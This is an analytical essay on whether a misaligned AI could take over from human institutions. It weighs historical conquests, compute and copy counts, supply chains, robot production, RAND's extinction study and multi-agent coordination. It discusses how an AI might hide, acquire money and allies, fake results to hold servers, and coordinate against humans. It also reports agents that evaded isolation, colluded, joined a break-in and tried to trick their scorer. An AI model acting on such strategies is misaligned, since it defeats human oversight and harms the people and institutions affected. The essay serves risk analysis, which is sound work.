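Chess players can see the whole board and know that they are opponents, but an AI with few resources would have strong reasons to hide, acquire money and look for allies before anyone knew there was a contest. Several commenters on *When do brains beat brawn in chess* therefore found it implausible that an AI much cleverer than people would let itself be drawn into an open war against every army in the world. titotal replies that it might have no choice if someone discovered it early. An AI in hiding would also have to guess which of its activities people had noticed.

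Chess also has fixed rules, whereas in the real world an AI could invent a weapon or a form of fraud that nobody had prepared for. But governments can change the rules too. The commenters discussed Operation Bernhard, in which Nazi Germany forged British banknotes. One thought that a more ruthless version could have wrecked Britain's economy. Another replied that the government could have used tax and bank records to restore people's balances, then issued notes that were harder to forge. Similarly, if an AI exploited a flaw in the financial system, a central bank might suspend payments and reverse the AI's transactions, though this would only help if officials noticed in time.

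Chess players also can't add pieces except by promoting a pawn, whereas an AI and its opponents could both add to their resources during a conflict. Chess players take turns too, so an engine that thinks a thousand times faster than its opponent still has to wait for each move. In a real conflict, an AI with that speed advantage could keep acting while an institution was still organizing its response.

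Concealment, invention and speed mostly help an AI that nobody has noticed yet. Once institutions know about it, their power to change rules and their control of physical production matter more. titotal's scenario of a missile strike on a server farm assumes that somebody has found where the AI is running.

### Cortés, Pizarro and Albuquerque

Tiny forces have sometimes overcome huge material disadvantages. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, uses three historical examples to argue against the claim that taking over the world requires first having more power than everyone else combined.

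Hernán Cortés set out for Mexico in 1519 with 600 men, 16 horses and ten cannon, according to Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest in the New World*, and two years later he held the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlán. Francisco Pizarro invaded the Inca Empire with a few hundred men. Macmillan recounts that the Inca ruler Atahualpa knew they were coming and invited them to meet him, and that they ambushed him, extorted an enormous ransom in gold and then executed him. Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about a thousand European soldiers when he seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal in the early sixteenth century.

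Kokotajlo argues that better weapons can't fully explain the success of conquistadors such as Cortés and Pizarro. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had trained them to use his equipment and then gone home. He thinks the invaders were also better at strategy and diplomacy, probably because they had more experience of conquest. Pizarro, for example, could copy Cortés. The invaders succeeded even though they knew little about the places they invaded and often fought among themselves. Cortés had defied his superiors and had to defeat a force they sent to arrest him. On this view, an AI could take over with only a moderate advantage in skill, even without miraculous technology or perfect information.

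Many historians emphasize local allies, disease and civil war in explaining the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires. Cortés lost control of Tenochtitlán in 1520 and retook it the next year with new indigenous allies after a three-month siege (Christianity Today's *Hernando Cortés*). Thousands of warriors from Tlaxcala, an old enemy of the Aztecs, fought on his side, so comparing 600 Spaniards with an empire gives the wrong force ratio. Smallpox had killed thousands of people in the city and was as important to the conquest as military resources and strategy, according to Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires*. In Peru, Atahualpa had just fought a civil war against his half-brother when the Spaniards arrived.

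Kokotajlo replied that disease did not help Albuquerque. He also estimated that Cortés landed with about a thousandth of Tenochtitlán's troops, so he would still have been outnumbered a hundred to one even if disease had destroyed 90 percent of the city's strength. One critic answered that a society that loses nine-tenths of its people may also lose its chain of command and, with it, nearly all its ability to resist. Kokotajlo at first conceded that such conquests might require a time of chaos, but changed his mind after reading three histories of the period.

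The importance of allies strengthens his argument more than it weakens it, because an AI could look for allies too. He imagines a faction of people with AI advisers defeating its rivals, and the advisers ending up in charge. Something similar happened in Mexico, where Cortés asserted Spanish authority over the groups that had helped him win. The Tlaxcalans had good reasons to fight the Aztecs, but they misjudged what the Spanish would do afterwards.

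These conquests refute the claim that a conqueror must start with more power than its victims. They are much weaker evidence about intelligence, since there is no reason to think Spaniards were more intelligent than Aztecs or Incas. The Spaniards had steel, horses, experience and, by luck, immunity to smallpox. Spain also sent settlers and officials to govern what the conquistadors had taken, and an AI would need some equivalent to keep control. Albuquerque had better ships and guns, but he held ports and sea routes and never ruled India.

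Other expeditions of the same kind failed. Pánfilo de Narváez, who had led the force sent to arrest Cortés, marched into Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, and only four lived to reach Mexico. Kokotajlo doubts that luck explains three conquests from the same corner of Europe within a few decades, and they probably did have common causes. But anyone using these conquests to estimate an AI's chances would also need to count the expeditions that failed.

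### How much better can a strategist be?

Barak and Edelman argue that extra intelligence gains little when a goal takes years and involves many people, because no one can plan such a goal in detail in advance. Cortés, for example, could not have planned his conquest in detail from Cuba. Barak and Edelman compare strategy to weather forecasting. A powerful computer predicts tomorrow's weather much better than a rule of thumb, but neither can do much better than the seasonal average for a day six months ahead. An AI would therefore be a much better engineer than a human, but might be only slightly better as a chief executive, if at all.

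Barak and Edelman's evidence about people comes from Swedish men's scores on the army's entrance examinations. Doctors scored 1.2 standard deviations above the average, chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees 0.85, members of parliament 0.7, and mayors 0.6. Barak and Edelman say that if quick processing of information were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1 percent, about three standard deviations above the average.

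The same figures can support the opposite view. Chief executives of companies with 10 to 24 employees averaged only 0.4, so scores rose with company size. Careers also depend on ambition, contacts and luck, which would keep many of the highest scorers out of these jobs even if intelligence helped people do them well. And the differences among Swedish men are tiny compared with the gap people worry about between AI and humans.

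An AI might also do without a long plan. It could improvise, as the conquistadors did, and take opportunities as they came up. Unpredictability protects a weaker player most when everything depends on a single contest. Suppose an AI had a 55 percent chance of winning each of many contests, such as lawsuits, trades or attempts to break into networks. It would win more than half of them about 82 percent of the time over 100 contests, and more than 99.9 percent of the time over 1,000. This assumes that the contests are independent and that no single defeat is fatal, for example by exposing the whole operation.

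Barak and Edelman's more important argument is that an AI with long-term goals would have to beat humans who had the help of the best AI limited to short tasks people can check, such as designing a bridge or writing a program. It would have a decisive advantage only if the short-task systems were much weaker in the areas that mattered. The argument depends on those systems staying obedient and on the humans deciding quickly enough to use them.

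The essay dates from the time of GPT-3, and some of its reasoning is now outdated. Barak and Edelman expected long tasks to be very hard to train for, because a system rewarded only at the end receives almost no useful signal if it usually fails on the way. If each step has a probability *p* of ending in failure, the chance of completing *H* steps is (1 − *p*)^*H*, which falls exponentially as *H* grows. But METR has found that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete has grown exponentially. Those tasks take people hours or days, though, and nobody has yet tested an AI on a strategy that takes years to succeed or fail.

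### Capability and power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote the essay "AI as Normal Technology", think the word "intelligence" confuses capability, which is what a system can do, for example in a test, with power, which is its ability to change its surroundings. They hope that separating the two will let people "reason clearly about a world with advanced AI" (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). In their newsletter of the same name, they argue that AI causes benefits and harms when people use it, not when a laboratory develops it. Many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it couldn't remove them by improving its own design.

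Narayanan updated the argument in a talk to machine-learning researchers in the summer, *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026). When electricity became available, factory owners at first just replaced their steam engines with electric ones, and this did not work well. The large gains came after they reorganised the whole factory around electricity, which took about 40 years. Similarly, a medical treatment may need 10 to 15 years of clinical trials however quickly somebody thinks of it.

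These examples show how slowly lawful organisations turn capability into power. They are a poorer guide to a rogue AI, which would not wait for approval to steal money or break into a network. But it would face many of the same delays in running factories or governing a country. Narayanan and Kapoor also say their view is partly a prescription, and that the limits on an AI's power *should* lie outside the AI. A company that gives an AI agent its passwords and bank accounts has removed some of those limits.

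Narayanan and Kapoor argue that tools and learning limit human ability more than biology does. A person from the ancient world would consider people today superintelligent, although human brains are much the same. Since AI is one of those tools, better AI also makes people more capable. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans, especially teams using simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events or persuading people to act against their own interests.

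The writer Scott Alexander objects that evolution never selected humans for accurate forecasting, so it would be surprising if they had reached the limit of what is possible. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that they never meant a biological limit. They think forecasting has a fairly simple structure, so a good team with good data can extract nearly all the available information, whereas in chess enormous amounts of calculation keep improving play. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but the history of chess gives a reason for caution. Barak and Edelman recall that teams of humans and engines consistently beat engines alone in the 1990s and 2000s, but later engines became so strong that the human partner apparently had nothing to add.

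The prediction about persuasion may also matter less than it seems. The Tlaxcalans did not think they were acting against their own interests when they joined Cortés, and an AI could likewise offer people something they already wanted. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* raises the related worry that if AI takes over most of an executive's decisions, it is unclear what the executive still controls. The executive might keep the legal authority to refuse the AI's advice but no longer know enough to do so.

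AI's results in 2026 count against one of Narayanan's claims and support another. He said in his talk that language models seemed nowhere close to the great feats of human scientific invention, apart from a few possible exceptions in narrow areas of mathematics. That judgement now looks badly out of date, because OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem a few months later and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with AI followed in November. He also said that AI is much better at tasks whose results a machine can check. These successes fit that pattern, since a computer can check a proof, and so does the models' weaker showing on Epoch AI's everyday work.

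His team's measurements of reliability may be more relevant to takeover. Over about two years of model releases, accuracy on two sets of tasks rose sharply, while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. Reliability covers whether an agent gets the same result each time, copes with small changes, recognises its own mistakes and avoids irreversible damage. Suppose a secret plan has 50 steps, any of which could expose it. If each step has a 95 percent chance of staying hidden, the whole plan has about an 8 percent chance. At 99 percent per step, it has about a 61 percent chance. A brilliant but erratic AI would probably get caught. However, later models may be much steadier, and an AI that had spread widely enough might survive being discovered.

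## What would an AI need besides intelligence?

Like an army, an AI would depend on daily supplies and on whoever delivers them. Russia's numerical advantage near Kyiv in 2022 helped it little, partly because its columns lacked fuel and food. An AI runs on computers that need power, cooling and repair. Nearly all of this comes from companies and governments, the institutions that a rogue AI would be trying to defeat.

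### What keeps an AI running

Epoch AI counts the world's AI chips in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. By January 2026 the total had passed 15 million, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, and this hardware needed more than 10 gigawatts of electricity, roughly twice what New York City uses. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* bases its power figures on the chips alone and notes that a whole data centre draws about twice as much, so the full demand may be closer to 20 gigawatts.

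OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the computers they use from cloud companies. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the advanced chips. In a debate with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra says AI companies are already straining TSMC's capacity (Cotra and Lee, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, 2026).

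| Need | Who provides it today | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Designers such as Nvidia and Google; factories, above all TSMC's | Over 15 million H100-equivalents, January 2026 |
| Electricity | Power stations, grid operators, fuel suppliers | Over 10 gigawatts for those chips |
| Servers and buildings | Cloud companies and data-centre developers | Five companies own 71 percent of computing power, end of 2025 |
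| Cooling | Makers of chillers and pumps, water companies, site engineers | – |
| Networks | Telecommunications companies and their repair crews | – |
| Spare parts | Makers of servers, transformers, pumps and fans | – |
| Repair | Technicians, electricians, specialists from the manufacturers | – |

Nobody seems to publish comparable totals for the last four rows. Cotra would like someone to map the whole system and count how many people could stop working before it affected the AIs. She guesses that today's AIs depend on tens of millions of people, and Lee does not dispute this. Most of these people work far from any data centre, including miners, loggers and the crews who climb poles to replace fibre-optic cable.

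### How long would a data centre run without people?

There is no good estimate of how long a large data centre would run if its staff and suppliers stopped coming to work. Cooling and power equipment is a bigger weakness than the chips because each unit serves so many of them. One seized pump or tripped breaker might shut down a whole hall until somebody fixed it. The chips would probably not fail first. If 5 percent of them broke each year and nobody replaced them, about 60 percent would still work after ten years (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60), and software can move work away from the broken ones.

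The electricity grid is probably even more fragile. Its operators have to match supply to demand constantly, gas and coal plants need fuel, and storms bring down lines. Without workers, a grid might fail within days or weeks. Backup generators usually have enough fuel for a few days.

A much smaller AI could last far longer. A few chips with their own solar panels and batteries would not need the grid, and panels can work for about 30 years. With a couple of remotely operated robots, the AI could collect more chips and panels from abandoned buildings. It might eventually rebuild a crude chip industry, which could be simpler than today's because some of today's complexity comes from decades of cutting costs. But it would start with a tiny fraction of its former computing power, and any surviving humans could also use those years to recover.

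All of this assumes that everyone disappears at once. In most wars, power workers keep turning up as long as they can get to work and someone pays them. An AI that depended on a data centre would therefore have a strong reason to avoid disrupting wages, roads and food in an attack.

### Karnofsky's count of copies

The best-known argument that an AI could overcome these handicaps comes from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. He argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that AI systems no cleverer than people could still defeat them by outnumbering them. Training a model takes far more computing power than running it, so whoever trains the first human-level AI will already have enough computers to run a huge number of copies.

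Karnofsky took his estimates from a report by Cotra, with some adjustments. He assumed that training would take 10³⁰ arithmetic operations and that running one copy would take 10¹⁴ operations a second. A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so the computing used for training could instead provide

10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ ÷ (3.15 × 10⁷) ≈ 3.2 × 10⁸ copy-years,

or roughly 300 million copies running for a year each. That is more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, including reserves, and about 6 percent of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky treats it as a starting point, because the copies could earn money to rent more computers and could find ways to run more copies on each one.

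He chose both inputs to fit an early arrival of human-level AI, rather than measuring them. He assumes that running the AI takes a tenth of the compute in the report's central estimate, and that training it takes ten times the compute the report expected to be available in 2036. He says the report's central assumptions would give an even larger population.

The figure of 300 million copies represents total running time, not the number of copies running at once. Running that many at once would take about 3.2 × 10²² operations a second. An H100 can perform at most 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at 8-bit precision, the standard that Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* uses for its comparisons. The copies would therefore need about 16 million H100s, roughly as many as the world had in January 2026.

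A better update starts from the computers developers actually use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates these for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI. On Karnofsky's assumption, an H100 running at top speed can run about 20 copies. Chips rarely reach that speed in practice, so the table's last column assumes 30 percent of it, purely as an illustration.

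| Computers | H100-equivalents | Copies at top speed | Copies at 30 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2025 | 1.74 million | 34 million | 10 million |
| All five developers, December 2025 | 6.13 million | 121 million | 36 million |
| World, January 2026 | Over 15 million | About 300 million | About 90 million |

These figures are already out of date. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, and the company committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Across the industry, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter doubles every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Even so, 10³⁰ operations was far out of reach at the end of 2025, when all of OpenAI's chips running at top speed for a year would have performed about 1.1 × 10²⁹.

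Another method gives a similar order of magnitude. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* compares the amount of text that OpenAI's models could process in a day with the amount a person reads, thinks and writes in a working day, and estimates 7 million digital workers. The estimate covers only tasks that the models could already do.

The electricity figures are perhaps more worrying than the headcount. OpenAI's computers had a capacity of 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, or about 55 watts per copy. At that rate, a million copies would need 55 megawatts, about as much as 43,000 American homes, or 180 megawatts if the chips ran at 30 percent of top speed. Either amount could be supplied to a single large data centre. If each copy needed ten times the computing, as in the report's central estimate, a million would need ten times the power and be much harder to hide.

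Karnofsky thinks a hostile AI would look for an "AI headquarters", meaning property where it could run servers and factories safe from shutdown. Human allies could rent it in their own names. Or the AI could use a company's servers for something else while faking results so that the machines appeared to be earning the company money. He argues that keeping AI on a small share of the world's computers would not remove the danger, because one escaped copy would then find plenty of other machines to rent or steal. An escaped copy would already have some room to do this. Epoch AI estimates in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. But most of the remaining chips belong to a few cloud companies, which can check who their customers are.

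The calculation leaves out several things that would reduce the AI's advantage. It is based only on how much arithmetic the chips can do, but memory often limits how many copies of a large model a chip can serve. It counts every copy as a competent employee, but the models in Epoch AI's test of everyday work did not meet that standard. It also leaves out the computers' other users. OpenAI's computers serve around a billion people, some of whom would notice if the service stopped.

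Karnofsky's most important assumption, made for the sake of argument, is that AI copies all over the world coordinate against humans, including the copies that humans rely on for help. If half of them stayed obedient, institutions would have as many digital workers as the attacker and nearly all of the physical ones. His copies can do anything "a human working remotely from a computer could do", which excludes physical tasks such as replacing a pump.

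### Must an AI automate industry first?

Cotra calls AI systems "self-sufficient" if they have enough mines, factories, power plants and robots to keep increasing their own numbers even if every human died. She thinks such systems are more likely than not to exist within ten years. Lee puts the chance at less than 10 percent within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10 or 20 percent chance that they never exist.

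An AI that got rid of people before that date would cut off its own supplies. If Lee is right, a rogue AI would have to depend on humans for decades, and institutions would have that long to discover it.

Lee's case rests on how slowly machines spread even after they work. Six years ago he visited a university campus where a company called Starship was delivering lunches with wheeled robots that seemed ready to go everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still not everywhere, even though they needed no great technical breakthrough. He expects humanoid robots to take another 10 to 20 years to go from a good prototype to 100 million or a billion affordable machines, and he does not think a good prototype exists yet. A human hand has a dense sense of touch and heals when cut. A robot whose elbow motor wears out in a week is useless to most businesses, even if it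 performs well in demonstrations.

Cotra thinks the robots' main weakness is their control software. This is probably the most important point on which they disagree, because better software could improve every existing robot within days, whereas factories would have to build better hands one pair at a time.

They also disagree about tacit knowledge, the know-how that workers have never written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. His reason is that thousands of people in Taiwan each know the right settings for a particular machine. Cotra replies that companies have a strong incentive to train AI on this knowledge, since chip production holds back the whole industry. A sufficiently general AI could work out the rest by trial and error. Her reply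 is more convincing for chip factories than for the many obscure suppliers behind them, where automation would save much less money.

Damon Binder of Coefficient Giving, as Open Philanthropy is now called, has calculated how fast industry could grow once machines could do all the work. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, used US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. The principle is easier to see with a single industry that makes only machines. If *r* is the yearly output of new machines per existing machine, after replacing those that wear out, and *s* is the share of that output that goes back into production, the number of machines grows at a rate

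*g* = *s* × *r*,

and doubles every ln 2 ÷ *g* years. With *r* = 0.8, full reinvestment doubles the stock in about 10 months, and reinvesting half doubles it in about 21.

Binder calculates the mix of industries that can grow fastest together. A fully automated economy using 2017 American production methods would double its output roughly every year, or every 20 months if it reinvested half. Today's economy grows much more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of what it produces, and because extra factories are of little use without extra workers.

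Getting to that point would take longer. Binder expects that, starting from today's factories, overall production would take several years to double even if human-level AI arrived now. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two. His estimate is cautious in assuming no new inventions, but it also assumes that AI can do every industrial job, which Lee doubts.

Binder argues that the economy could grow greatly even if some jobs resist automation. If humans still had to do one task in 20, he says, output could grow 20-fold before the economy ran short of workers. This is a good argument about growth, but it doesn't show that an AI could take over, because the people doing the last 5 percent of tasks could still stop production by going on strike.

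A rogue AI would not own this economy either. But companies and governments would build it for profit, so a patient AI might let them. Karnofsky expects something like this, with AI systems mostly behaving well while their numbers and responsibilities grow, until they see a chance to act together. He compares them to people before a revolution, who mostly avoid isolated, hopeless attacks.

Other people think an AI would not have to wait, because it could use human helpers, stolen money or new technology. Cotra considers the number of helpers it would need especially important. If a few hundred or a few thousand people could keep AI running, a small group of willing or coerced helpers might be enough. Lee can imagine an AI directing unskilled workers through cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace them. He still thinks it would need a great many people, because the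 work is spread across so many places, such as a mine in Chile that supplies a factory with ore.

Stolen money could pay for much of this, as long as the economy kept working. An AI with a billion dollars could rent servers, hire engineers and order transformers. If its attack closed the banks and the transformer factories, the money would be worthless.

New technology is the hardest shortcut to assess. Cotra does not rule out that an AI far more intelligent than humans could avoid the need for ordinary robots by directing laboratory research that produces tiny self-replicating machines, perhaps partly biological. Lee thinks a clever enough AI would probably find something, but that it might take decades. Neither has data, because nobody has built such a machine. Still, forecasts based on robot production cover only one possible route.

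### How fast could robots take over the work?

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates how many ordinary robots the world made in 2025 and how many it could make if demand suddenly soared at the end of 2027. The last two columns give yearly output by the end of 2030.

| Type | Made in 2025 | Recent doubling time | Achievable | More ambitious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
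| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months | 2–5 million | 8–15 million |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years | – | – |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years | – | – |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years | 100–200 million | 300–500 million |

The doubling time for humanoids is an unreliable guide to future production, because production started from almost nothing and most buyers want the robots for research or publicity. If the trend continued, the world would make about 75 million a year in 2031. Denain and Rivière think physical limits would prevent this. A new factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West. Each humanoid also needs 20 to 40 reducers, the precision gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb, and current suppliers could make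 enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year.

War has sometimes greatly sped up manufacturing. American fighter plane production grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year during it. But the United States needed four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing, even with wartime urgency and government money.

Denain and Rivière assume that human managers run the expansion, and they mostly ignore that robots could help build more robots. Both assumptions could make their numbers too low for the later years. Binder, who includes robots making robots, expects robot production to reach tens of millions a year within a few years. The two forecasts are closer than they seem, because he counts every kind of industrial robot and they are most cautious about humanoids.

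Production figures say little about the size of a workforce unless the machines last. If factories make *P* robots a year and each works for *L* years, the number in service eventually settles at

*S* = *P* × *L*.

If factories made 10 million humanoids a year and each lasted five years, the workforce would level off at 50 million. That is in the range of Cotra's tens of millions of people, though a robot that worked day and night might replace several people. If each robot lasted only a year, the limit would be 10 million. If each broke down after a week and could not be repaired on the spot, as in Lee's example, it would be below 200,000. The size of the workforce therefore depends as much on durability as on factory output, but durability gets much less attention in forecasts.

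An AI might also take over existing robots. RAND researchers warn policymakers that millions of robots could be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI. For now, most of these robots are vacuum cleaners and drones. Controlling them all would let an AI cause a lot of trouble, but it could not use them to repair a power station.

### RAND's extinction study

In 2025 RAND published a study of whether AI could cause human extinction, led by the physical scientist Michael Vermeer. He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it. In *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, published in Scientific American, Vermeer explains that they asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to. Social collapse did not count as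 extinction, and a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species, so the AI had to kill practically everyone.

| Threat | Finding | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | No plausible route to extinction | People are too numerous and too widely scattered, even for all of the 12,000 or so warheads in the world |
| Pathogens | Uncertain, but the team could not rule it out | Isolated communities would survive unless the AI reached them too |
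| Atmospheric change | A true extinction threat in principle | The AI would have to organise chemical production on a vast scale and hide its purpose |

The last scenario would require industrial greenhouse gases much stronger than carbon dioxide, because people could escape carbon dioxide warming by moving towards the poles. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, which quotes the report at length, reports that the team said this scenario could falsify its hypothesis but found it "unclear how AI might be instrumental". The researchers also acknowledge that an attacker could combine methods, using one to kill the survivors of another.

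They conclude that an AI would need four capabilities, and that its attempt would fail if it lacked any of them:

- It would have to adopt extinction as an objective.
- It would have to gain control of the physical systems that create the threat.
- It would have to persuade or deceive people into helping, and stay hidden for long enough.
- It would have to keep operating without human maintainers.

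The last of these is the same supply problem. An AI would have to keep acting after most people had died to kill the remaining survivors, but the team thinks the infrastructure that AI now depends on would "almost certainly shut down" by then. Vermeer still thinks someone could plausibly build an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps unintentionally.

The study is useful because it traces each threat past the first disaster to its final outcome. But it tests for extinction, which is much harder to achieve than takeover. A pandemic that left 800,000 people alive would not count as extinction, though no government would probably survive it in a recognisable form. The study also covers only three threats, all chosen from those people already knew about.

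Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* argues that an AI could take control before attacking. It could then set some people against others or have them make weapons under a false pretext, and it would have no reason to hurry. This is a fair criticism of any scenario in which the AI attacks first and has to manage afterwards. However, it doesn't explain how the AI would take control, and an AI that had done so would already have a decisive advantage, whether or not it went on to kill anyone.

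### Destroying institutions and replacing them

An AI that only wanted to destroy institutions would need far fewer resources than one that wanted to replace them. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* argues that an AI could kill everyone and itself, or rule by enslaving people, without any robots, but that it would need an independent robot industry to rule a world without humans.

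| Aim | What the AI needs to succeed | What it needs afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Destroy institutions, whatever happens to itself | Some means of mass harm | Nothing |
| Destroy institutions and survive on a small scale | The same, plus protected chips and power | Spare parts and a few robots |
| Rule through people | Control over those who give orders and pay wages | Working industry and, for now, tens of millions of workers |
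| Rule without people | An automated industry that survives the conflict | Mines, factories and robots that can replace themselves |

The essay describes an AI that secretly takes power in one country, builds a robot economy there in about a year, and then attacks the rest of the world. A year looks far too short, because building a single factory takes most of a year and the essay expects chip factories to be the main difficulty. The essay also says that an industry comparable in size to the world economy would be hard to hide, and that the AI's country would be most vulnerable while building it.

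Destructive attacks can also damage what the attacker needs later. An AI that wanted working chip factories would have reason to spare the power companies, ports and banks that keep them running. Wartime Germany similarly gained most from the occupied countries with the strongest economies. If the AI used its most destructive options, it would cut off its own supplies, so it would first need to stockpile enough to last until it could make what it needed.

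This restraint would weaken as automation advanced. As long as AI depends on tens of millions of people in many countries, an AI has to keep most of the world economy going to survive. If it depended on only a few thousand workers, it could try to gather and protect them and let everything else collapse.

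## Would AI agents organise and adapt better than the institutions facing them?

An AI with enough chips, power and human helpers would still have to organise them. The usual argument for a decisive advantage, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reconstruct it, assumes that large groups of AI systems can work together. Whether an AI could gain such an advantage depends largely on whether thousands of agents can work together better than an army or a ministry, and on which side adapts faster to the other's responses.

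### Copies as an organisation

An institution that needs 10,000 engineers may spend years hiring and training them. An AI can start another copy as soon as it has a free computer, and the new copy knows everything its model learned in training. Copies can read a long report in seconds, and they don't get tired or quit. If the copies also share a goal, they could do without much of the supervision and auditing that institutions need partly because employees have their own aims.

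Copies of one model may not share a goal, because each works from its own instructions and from whatever it has read since it started. Two copies told to keep different services running might compete for the same spare computer. A copy working for a government might try to stop one working for a criminal.

Copies also have the same weaknesses. Suppose each of three human inspectors misses 10 percent of faults, and their mistakes are independent. Then only 0.1 percent of faults get past all three (0.1³). If three identical copies miss the same 10 percent, the second and third inspections catch nothing more. An opponent who finds a message that deceives one copy can probably use it to deceive the rest, and false reports spread between copies as fast as accurate ones.

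Identical agents can also crowd onto the same option, as Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) found in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*. Each of 16 agents had one job to finish before a deadline, using either of two simulated servers. In one test, nine jobs remained at the last decision, when server A could take six and server B two. If *m* agents chose A and *b* chose B, the number of jobs completed was

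*C* = min(*m*, 6) + min(*b*, 2).

In one experiment, nine agents each chose between A and B. When the researchers showed every agent a record that A was working, all nine chose A in each of 24 groups running Claude Haiku 5.5, so each group completed six jobs and left B idle. Seven agents at A and two at B would have completed eight jobs, and agents that picked A independently with a probability of 7/9 would have completed about 7.4 on average. Giving each agent a different number, with no instructions about how to use it, spread the requests between A and B and raised the number of completed jobs in groups running two other models.

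### Ten thousand agents on one problem

OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026 shows that a group of thousands of agents can produce something useful. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the successful group had roughly 10,000 agents running at once and found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. Work on the problem took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion tokens of output. If those 10,000 agents did all of it, each sent about three messages an hour and wrote some 48,000 tokens per message, so they evidently worked mostly alone. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". Ten thousand human specialists working the same hours at $100 an hour would have cost $88 million, if anyone could have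 assembled them.

OpenAI's researchers did some of the organising. They gave different versions of the problem to separate groups of agents, so that some tried to prove what others tried to disprove. When nearly 100 agents solved a related problem in about 50 hours, the researchers moved agents from other problems and gave them that result. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. An escaped AI would have to make such decisions itself. It would also lack a reliable check on most of its work, since no computer can verify in advance whether, for example, a minister will believe a forged letter.

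Checking the output is already a bottleneck for people who run groups of AI agents. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) gave ordinary coding agents a research scope, access to the literature and an instruction to keep making progress, but no scientific ideas. Within weeks the agents produced research notes, draft papers and formal proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science. The researchers found no major scientific error in the part they checked, and estimated that checking the rest would take them months. An institution that relied on agents against a rogue AI would face the same backlog and have less time to clear it.

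### Agents that organised themselves

In July 2026 OpenAI tested tens of thousands of agents on their ability to exploit flaws in software. It meant to isolate them from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of these later took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, studied how the agents had worked together, using about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

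No person set up this organisation, and it grew quickly. Within a few hours of the first message, more than 50 agents had joined and sent over a thousand messages. One agent became the main coordinator and, while it was active, sent about a tenth of all assignments. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that traced back to the coordinator. The agents named owners for shared files and agreed on signals for pausing or vetoing a step. After one of them accidentally posted under another's name, at least 19 published keys so others could verify their messages.

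The coordination was uneven. One agent announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for a veto and then went ahead. Several crashed their own runs while experimenting. Another predicted the next wave of machine resets from very little evidence, but others soon showed that the prediction was wrong.

Their motive was narrow: they wanted to trick the program that would score their work. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of them impossible tasks. An AI classifier examined the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, and could count an agent under more than one motive. It recorded an interest in the scoring program for 97, an interest in solutions or other agents' records for 89, and a wish to help other agents for 21. This is weak evidence that AI agents would unite to overthrow a government.

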